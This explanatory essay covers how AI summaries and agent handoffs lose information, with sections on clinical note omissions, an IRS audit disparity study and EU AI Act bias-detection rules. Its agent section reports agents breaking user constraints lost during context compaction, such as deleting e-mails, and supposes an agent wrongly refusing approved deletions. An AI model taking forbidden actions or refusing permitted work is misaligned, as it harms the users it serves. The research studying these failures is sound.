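Wang and colleagues tried telling the model to keep every constraint when it summarized the chat histories. Retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3, so most constraints were still lost.

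Their better solution takes the job away from the summarizer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message from the user as it arrives:

1. It decides whether the message contains an instruction meant to last beyond the current request.
2. If so, it writes the instruction as one sentence and adds it to a list, unless the list already has it.
3. When the software compacts the history, it attaches the whole list after the summary.

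The small model reads one message at a time, so an instruction can't get lost among 100,000 tokens of e-mails and search results. It also sees the assistant's previous reply, which helps it interpret messages such as "do that going forward".

| Setting | Retained by the summary | Retained by the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
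| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Reading all the user's messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. Action constraints, the type that Yue's agent broke, were the hardest to catch, but the list retained 88% of them.

These retention figures are a form of recall, so they don't measure how often the small model mistakes a one-off request for a permanent rule. Such mistakes could make an agent too restrictive. The small model checks the existing list only to avoid duplicates, so removing an instruction the user has withdrawn would need a separate step. Without that step, an agent could keep refusing to delete e-mails after the user had approved the deletion.

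Chen tested a similar method called pinning, in which the software copies a rule word for word into the history after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the rule took up only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. Rules placed in the system message, which the developer writes and many programs don't compact, were equally safe, but users typically give their instructions in the conversation.

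For some actions, the software can enforce the rule without relying on the agent. The deletion tool in the inbox experiment required no separate confirmation. If it had required the user to click a button, all 30 sessions would have stopped at that point, whatever the summary contained. A confirmation step works for deleting files or sending payments, but it is harder to apply to an instruction such as "never include my name in your replies".

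That instruction is one of the three information constraints in CONPACT, all of which protect privacy. The other two forbid the agent from writing down the user's phone number and from opening a confidential folder. With the structured prompt, gpt-oss-120b retained 53% of these constraints when it summarized tool-use histories and none when it summarized chats. Summarizing a history reduces the amount of personal data in it, but the summary could keep a phone number as a useful fact and lose the rule that protects it.

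The list of constraints retained 92% of these privacy rules. The list can itself contain private information, since an instruction such as "don't mention my diagnosis to my employer" reveals that the user has a diagnosis. Whoever stores the list has to protect it like the rest of the user's data.

### Handoffs between agents

An agent can also miss an instruction because another agent never passed it on. Many systems divide a large task among several agents, and a coordinating agent may give part of the work to a sub-agent that hasn't seen the original conversation.

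For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected records of seven open-source multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and other tasks. Experts read more than 150 of these records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and named the failures they found without starting from a fixed list.

Three of them then labeled the same small samples independently. At first they barely agreed, scoring 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the definitions, the average rose to 0.88. The resulting list, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 types of failure. A language model, which agreed well with the experts, labeled the remaining records.

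In one example, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an e-mail address. The second agent read the app's instructions, which said that the username was a phone number. It tried the e-mail address anyway, and when the login failed, it asked the supervisor for the correct username and password without mentioning that the username was a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong, and the login kept failing.

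MAST groups the failures into three categories. In the final version of the study, which covers 1,642 records, poor specification and system design account for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and inadequate checking of the result for 23.5%. It would be a mistake to treat the whole second category as lost information. It also includes agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning, for example, while the loss of conversation history belongs to the first category. Three of the 14 types concern missing information most directly:

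| Type of failure | Share in the first 200 or so records | Share in all 1,642 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing part of the conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Withholding information that another agent needs | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Acting on an assumption instead of asking | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Total | 16.6% | About 10% |

By this count, agents failed to ask for missing information roughly eight times as often as they withheld information. An agent that receives a poor handoff can make up for it by asking, just as a doctor can ask a patient about travel. But the labels are less certain than the percentages make them seem, because several causes can produce the same missing fact, as Cemri and colleagues point out.

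*AgentAsk* (2025) attributes a much larger share of errors to handoffs than MAST does. Its audit of 824 logs found that most errors arose when agents made mistakes within their own abilities or passed on unclear or incomplete information. The audit examined each message between agents, which draws attention to handoffs, while MAST covers entire runs.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 63% belonged to types that MAST leaves out. The 10% is therefore a share of only the failures that MAST covers, in systems that mostly used models from 2024.

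### How much a sub-agent should know

A coordinating agent could avoid incomplete handoffs by giving every sub-agent the whole history. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared this with two alternatives on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. In one, the sub-agents received only their instructions. In the other, the coordinator selected and shortened the parts of the history relevant to each task.

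The selected history gave the best results. Sub-agents with only their instructions lacked important details from earlier steps, while the full history often distracted them with irrelevant ones. Giving an agent less of the history can therefore improve its work as well as protect privacy. But the coordinator has to recognize which parts are relevant, and it can easily overlook a side constraint for the same reason that summaries leave it out.

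Guidance for developers is meant to prevent this by specifying what a handoff should include. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the form of the answer, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A rule such as "suggest deletions but don't make any" would belong under permitted actions. *MS-Eval* (2026) instructs coordinating agents to make every handoff self-contained and, where possible, to return to a sub-agent that already has the relevant context instead of briefing a new one.

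*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a careful handoff between agents that translated mathematics into a form a computer can check. Each sub-agent could not see the coordinator's conversation, but the coordinator could attach background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. A later sub-agent could then avoid a dead end without reading how earlier ones had found it.

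Handoffs are harder when the agents work for different people. MAST counts withholding information as a failure because it assumes that all the agents share a goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents have separate users and private data, an agent can fail in the opposite way, by revealing something it should have withheld. If two people's agents are arranging a meeting, one may need to say that its user is busy on Tuesday afternoon, but it has no reason to add that the user will be at a cancer clinic.

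## AI summaries that clinicians read in place of the record

Like AI agents, clinicians often work from summaries, because they rarely have time to read a whole record. Language models now write consultation notes, overviews of patient records, and discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in the hospital. The clinician who signs or relies on one of these texts is responsible for catching its mistakes.

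### Why an omission is harder to find than an invention

A hallucination is a statement that the source doesn't support, and an omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out. If a summary says that a feverish patient takes warfarin, a doctor who doubts this can search the record for the word. But when the summary leaves out her trip to Ghana, nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to look for it.

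Checking for omissions also takes more reading than checking for hallucinations. A reviewer can find every hallucination by checking each sentence of the summary against the source, but has to read the whole source to find every omission.

AI checkers are much worse at finding omissions than at finding added or altered statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight versions of a checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

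People may not share this weakness. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and on average the doctors missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor fixed all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But a reply is short, and a doctor may know from training what it should include. Training can't reveal facts about a particular patient, such as a trip to Ghana.

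### Doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to look for both kinds of error. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, nearly all using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Each experiment produced 25 notes.

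Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked whether the transcript supported every sentence in the note, then whether every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript appeared in the note. They rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
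| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations in the notes they studied. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. That is true of a single error, but a doctor receives a whole note, so the total number of major errors of each kind also matters.

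The rates of 1.47% and 3.45% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of the note and the second is a share of the conversation. The conversation presumably includes greetings and small talk, so the share of relevant sentences missing from the notes must be higher than 3.45%. But a patient may take several sentences to describe one symptom, and one missing fact would then count as several omissions.

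The totals also combine results from good and bad prompts, and apparently from one set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so they aren't the error rate of any one product.

### What changing the prompt did

The number of omissions depended heavily on the instructions. Each figure below is a total for 25 notes.

| Change | Major omissions | Minor omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
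| More specific template and style rules | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 | 4 to 1 (major only) |
| Style rules and other revisions for notes in a fixed data format | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 | 4 to 3 (all) |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 | 4 to 25 (major only) |

In the first comparison, the original prompt included a warning that every decision was "life or death". The revised prompt replaced that warning with more specific instructions to state whether the patient had any drug allergies, keep quantities, and include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever. The new template also listed travel history as an item to include.

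Extracting facts before writing the notes made the notes worse. The model seems to have written the notes from the list of extracted facts instead of the transcript, so any fact missing from the list was also missing from the notes. That could explain the extra omissions, but not why major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25.

The best result was no major omissions in 25 notes, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as one note in nine. If 11% of all notes had a major omission, a sample of 25 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.89²⁵). The researchers also revised their prompts on the same transcripts they used to measure the improvement. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the earliest prompts.

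Asgari and colleagues say their best prompts produced fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found four omissions per human-written note. Their two best prompts left about 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, counting minor ones. But in their own comparison, clinicians writing notes omitted less than the model and hallucinated slightly more.

### Discharge summaries by models and physicians

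A discharge summary is harder to write than a note of one conversation because it draws on many notes by different people. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians for the same 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers didn't know which summary was the model's, and they could check both against the notes from the stay.

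| Average per summary | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm of each error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model's summaries contained more errors than the physicians', and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. A typical error by the model was no more dangerous than one by a physician. The reviewers judged that 11 errors, six by the model and five by physicians, could cause permanent harm, and 10 of the 11 were omissions. They nevertheless gave the two sets of summaries similar scores for overall quality and had no clear preference.

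Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, asked clinicians in a Dutch hospital to rate 292 pairs of summaries without seeing the patients' records. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and had a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 204 words and a score of 5 for the physicians'. Both reviewers trusted the model's summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%.

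Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these lacked the course of the illness and nearly half lacked the plan for further care, both of which a reader would expect to find. A missing allergy or trip abroad would be less obvious, though a reviewer might have noticed the omission if the other summary in the pair mentioned it. The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but without the record they could recognize only implausible ones.

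Mehri and colleagues point out that a family doctor often reads a discharge summary under the same conditions. Their study is therefore a fair test of whether readers will be satisfied, but it is also an example of blind oversight, since it can't show how much the summaries left out.

Physicians at Stanford used a tool called MedAgentBrief to draft discharge summaries for their own patients. TechTarget reports that they often found omissions but rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. The study described the omissions as identifiable during review, but the physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

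### Qualifiers that disappear

Some summaries at Stanford omitted diagnostic uncertainty, such as a competing diagnosis that doctors hadn't ruled out. A summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" still mentions the disease, so a checklist of facts might not catch the change.

The best evidence that models drop qualifiers comes from summaries of scientific papers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the originals and checked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a limit on whom it covers, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

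In one example, a trial found that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group but left out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had at least one broad conclusion, and how many of the AI-written summaries did.

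| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | Does not apply |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 produced almost the same number as Claude, and its difference from the abstracts just reached significance. Newer models have replaced all of these.

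The researchers also compared three of the models' summaries with those of experts who summarize articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, but the difference in frequency was smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many.

Some of the changes were harmless. The researchers counted a conclusion as broader if it said coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats instead of "did not", and they didn't judge whether the evidence justified the change. Clinicians drop qualifiers too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a human-written note that recorded a bruise as definite when the doctor had only said "i think".

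### The case for summaries

A full record doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated primary care record, while GPT-4 summarized one in 16 seconds. The clinicians' own summaries scored only slightly higher than GPT-4's, at 7.39 compared with 7.00. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that doctors in a group of real clinics spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing records before they had AI summaries, and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. Doctors who have three minutes to review a record that takes seven minutes to read will leave part of it unread, and nobody records which part.

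A summary can also draw attention to something a doctor would have missed. Stanford University (2026) describes a patient whose AI-written summary highlighted anemia. The anemia wasn't central to the hospital stay, but the patient's regular doctors needed to know about it.

In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial in which ninety Norwegian physicians wrote case summaries and care plans for three complex patients. One group had notes from a single source, another had notes from several sources, and a third had those notes plus summaries and charts. The extra notes made no significant difference, but adding summaries and charts improved the physicians' work without taking more time.

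The third group still had the notes, so the trial supports reading a summary only alongside the record. Few experiments have tested how well clinicians make decisions from a summary alone. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians had access to a summary while they answered questions about patients. They saved no significant amount of time, and some ignored the summaries after noticing what they took to be small errors. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomized trial with 284 physicians, but its stated target is their mental workload rather than the facts they miss.

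A direct test would give some doctors the full record and others only a summary, for patients whose treatment depends on a detail that summaries tend to omit. Few studies of medical summarization have examined safety. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analyzed risks to patients.

### Four ways to catch what is missing

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
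|---|---|---|
| Links from each statement to its source | Hallucinations and altered facts | Anything the summary never mentions |
| Required fields | Gaps in topics that someone anticipated | Unusual facts |
| A list of likely omissions | Specific facts left out of this summary | Facts that the software ranks too low |
| Sampled checks against the full record | Repeated faults in the system | Most individual errors |

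Source links let a doctor check a statement in seconds, for example by clicking on "takes warfarin" to see the original prescription. But a summary can have a correct link for every sentence and still omit the trip to Ghana. The reviewing software that Asgari and colleagues built also highlighted the closest match in the note for each part of the transcript. A passage with no good match may have been left out of the note.

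**Required fields.** A required field for travel history, with the options "yes", "no" and "not mentioned", shows the clinician when the information is missing. Allergies and medicines are also obvious candidates for required fields. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, in which missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines was the largest group of failures. Required fields could also encourage a model to make up entries. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

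*OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that compares a summary with the record and produces a ranked list of likely omissions. Two clinicians reviewed its top 10 suggestions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 suggestions meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. For 24 of the 25 summaries, they agreed on at least one meaningful omission. A doctor could read such a list much faster than the record, but clinicians evidently differ about what a summary should contain.

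Software that only flags suspect notes is less helpful. The most sensitive practical method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* lists the facts in a transcript and checks the note for each one. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the method would flag about 74 of them and about 50 of the 800 complete notes. About 126 of the 876 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is 14%, compared with 20% of all the notes, so a doctor couldn't safely treat an unflagged note as complete.

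**Sampled checks.** In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes for omissions, hallucinations and potential harm. If a fault affects a share p of notes, the chance that a random sample of n notes includes at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who reads 356 notes and recognizes every error has a 97% chance of finding a fault that affects one note in 100, but only a 30% chance of finding one that affects one in 1,000. A reviewer who caught only a third of errors, as the doctors who edited replies to patients did, would have a 70% chance of finding the more common fault.

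The reviewer also needs the full record or, for a consultation note, the recording or transcript, so the hospital has to keep that material until the check is finished.

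## Detecting racial disparity in tax audits without data on race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race or get the information from other agencies. It therefore has no record of race to consult, unlike a hospital, which can check a doubtful summary against the full record. Werfel, then the agency's commissioner, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in 2023 that "we do not and will not consider race" in selecting and auditing tax returns.

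This policy keeps the selection software from treating two identical returns differently because of race. It also meant that neither the IRS nor its overseers could count how many Black taxpayers the agency audited.

### How a rule without race can select one group more often

Suppose a tax agency receives 10,000 claims for a child credit. It audits 10% of the claims where the child's birth record doesn't name a father, and 1% of the rest. All the numbers are invented.

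| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with no father on record | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Audits of those claims | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Audits of other claims | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| Overall audit rate | 4.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

The rule treats everyone with the same birth record alike, but the agency audits Group A at more than twice the rate of Group B because the father's name is missing for 40% of Group A and 10% of Group B. With only the last column, the agency can confirm that its staff followed the rule but can't compare the groups.

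The gap alone doesn't prove that the rule is unfair. A missing name might predict false claims equally well in both groups, or it might mostly flag honest parents in Group A. To find out, an overseer would need the audit results as well as each person's group.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, looked for such a gap in about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighborhood, a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It amounts to multiplying odds:

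odds of being Black = starting odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighborhood ratio

Each ratio is how common the name or neighborhood is among Black people divided by how common it is among everyone else. If 12% of the population is Black, the starting odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. For someone whose first name is twice as common among Black people, whose surname is three times as common and whose neighborhood is four times as common, the odds are 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.27, which is a 77% probability that the person is Black.

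The multiplication assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighborhoods are unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that this is probably false, but they got similar results when they used the neighborhood alone.

The method gave 77% of taxpayers a probability of 10% or less, and 4.4% a probability of 90% or more. Nearly a fifth fell in between, so the estimates are much better suited to comparing groups than to classifying individuals.

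### Two estimates with the true gap between them

Suppose two neighborhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each. The estimated probability is 80% for everyone in the first and 20% for everyone in the second, and both estimates are accurate. An analyst can see only the last row of this invented table.

| Audit rate | First neighborhood (80%) | Second neighborhood (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 3.6% | 3.0% |
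| Other taxpayers | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Everyone | 3.2% | 1.4% |

Across both neighborhoods, the true rates are 3.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.12% for others, a gap of 2.36 percentage points.

Elzayn and colleagues used two estimators. The *probabilistic* estimator counts each person in the first neighborhood as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of another taxpayer. With 32 audits in the first neighborhood and 14 in the second, it gives:

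Black: (0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 14) / 1,000 = 2.84%

Other: (0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 14) / 1,000 = 1.76%

The estimated gap of 1.08 points is too small because the estimator divides each neighborhood's audits among racial groups in proportion to their population, although Black taxpayers were audited at a higher rate than their neighbors.

The *linear* estimator fits a straight line to audit rates and probabilities, then reads off the difference between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1:

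(3.2 − 1.4) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.0 points

This is too large because everyone in the first neighborhood faces an extra 0.6 points of risk whatever their race, and the line attributes that to race as well.

In general, let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 otherwise, let B do the same for being Black, and let b be the estimated probability. If D is the true gap, then in a large sample:

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

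linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if people with higher estimated probabilities are audited more often than others of the same race. When the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates, and the linear estimate is the higher one if both are positive and the lower one if both are negative. If the signs differ, both estimates are too high or both are too low, so the true gap lies outside the range between them.

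The researchers therefore needed some real data on race to find the signs of the two covariances. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for those claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). For everyone else, the estimate of the second covariance was too uncertain to determine its sign.

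### The gap and where it was concentrated

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is for workers with low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so a worker who owes no tax receives it as cash, and it is larger for people with children. The IRS conducts nearly all audits of EITC claimants by mail and usually holds back the refund until the audit is finished.

| Taxpayers | Overall audit rate | Gap, probabilistic estimate | Gap, linear estimate |
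|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.44% | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

These gaps mean the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The true gap among North Carolina's non-claimants was slightly above the linear estimate, so the last figure in the table isn't a reliable upper limit.

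In the researchers' main breakdown, about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. Higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants explained 70–73%, though other breakdowns put that share between 32% and 83%. The IRS audited Black claimants more than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so larger errors on Black claimants' returns didn't explain the difference.

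### What the selection software was set to find

Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chooses. To test other ways of choosing, Elzayn and colleagues used returns that the agency had audited at random for research. They simulated four selection rules, each with the same audit rate for EITC claimants as the IRS's own.

| Claimants selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
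|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap in audits reversed when the rule targeted all unpaid tax instead of credits that people shouldn't have received. According to public documents, the IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns targeted such credits.

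The two targets lead to audits of different people. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Auditors found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the EITC, and few of them were Black.

The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap, because the actual audits produced a wider one than a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have. The researchers found some evidence that prediction errors widened it. As in the invented example, birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

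Changing the target would raise the cost of auditing the same number of claimants nearly tenfold, because an audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost. The simulations left out some practical limits, such as which problems the IRS can investigate by mail.

None of these rules uses race. The researchers needed it only to detect the gap and compare the remedies, so the IRS could adopt a better rule and still keep race out of its selection software.

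### The agency's response

In September 2023, the IRS (2023) told Wyden that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits. It had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it planned to pilot two other ways of selecting returns to audit.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had cut these audits significantly and introduced a new scoring model. One pilot, which began in August 2024, selected returns by their business expenses. The IRS had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, though many fathers' numbers were still missing. But the IRS hadn't set measurable goals for reducing the disparity,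 and TIGTA warned that without them the IRS couldn't tell whether its changes had worked. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, using its own estimates of race.

Work on the disparity lost political support in early 2025, when the Trump administration closed the Treasury's Equity Hub. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the work had probably stalled. The IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to a government audit described by The Washington Times (2026).

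The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024 (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Audits still fall mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers (Hood, 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*). Pressure to audit the poorest may grow because the improper payment rate for refundable tax breaks rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*).

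Totals like these can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed. If the IRS halved its audits of EITC claimants but chose whom to audit in the same way, the audit rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for others. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be audited at almost three times the rate of others.

### The dispute over using race to check for bias

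The argument for measuring a racial disparity is that an agency can't correct it otherwise. In 2021, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found a disproportionate number of Earned Income Tax Credit audits in five southern states, but state-level data alone can't separate race from other differences between states. The IRS changed its methods only after researchers had estimated the disparity by race.

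One objection is that officials might misuse the information. America First Legal (2023), a conservative legal group, complained that President Biden's equity policy "racializes tax policy". It quoted an earlier warning from TIGTA's head that confidence in the tax system could fall if people believed the IRS was targeting taxpayers for improper reasons. Supporters of measurement can reply that the analysts don't choose whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues studied audits that had already happened. Leaving race off the tax form also protects people less than it seems to, since anyone with their names and addresses can estimate their race. Still, a later government could stop separating the analysts from the people who select audits, and self-reported race would be more accurate than an estimate.

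The danger of a breach also depends on what the agency stores. A thief who stole names and addresses could already estimate race, but a file of people's own answers about their race would reveal more. An agency can limit the damage by collecting answers from only a sample of people. The North Carolina match covered fewer than 2% of the returns in the study.

Consent is harder to deal with, because someone who has chosen not to state her race gets an estimated probability anyway. The analysts can publish only group totals and keep her estimate out of any decision about her, but that won't satisfy a person who objects to being classified at all. Asking permission also has a drawback. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the tax study, told Bloomberg Government for its article *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the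 question voluntary.

The estimates also contain errors. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) found that these errors generally make disparities look smaller than they are, as the probabilistic estimator did in the invented example. A small estimated gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and a large one is harder to attribute to these errors. The paper's correction, which relies on surnames, reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on party registration among North Carolina voters. Fisher and Goldin also worked on the tax study.

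Better statistics can't fix the tax study's racial categories. It counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, so it can't show whether the IRS audits Hispanic taxpayers more than white ones. On joint returns, it used only the race of the first-named spouse.

### The European Union's exception for bias detection

European law generally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias.

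Article 10(5) no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. (The changes to the GDPR that are still under negotiation are a separate proposal.) The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job effectively.
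- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
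- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

The exception now also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. One example in the law is software that scores applications for public permits. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities had asked in January for the exception to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary".

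The article doesn't require the newly covered groups to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The permission already applies, so until then providers may check for bias but don't have to under these rules.

Two of the conditions could make oversight harder. If bias returns after an organization has deleted the data, a reviewer will have to collect it again. Article 4a also doesn't specify whether estimates from names and addresses count as "other data". If they do, an organization might have to show that estimates are inadequate before it could ask people directly.

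### Keeping race from the model but not from the auditor

An organization that treats oversight as a separate purpose for using data can give its auditors data on race while withholding it from the model that makes decisions. It can do this in at least three ways.

| Design | Who can link race to a named person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate custody | A small team outside the selection process | Depends on the team and on the rules that separate it |
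| Voluntary survey | Whoever runs the survey | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Encrypted computation | Only whoever already holds the data on race | Answers only the questions built into it |

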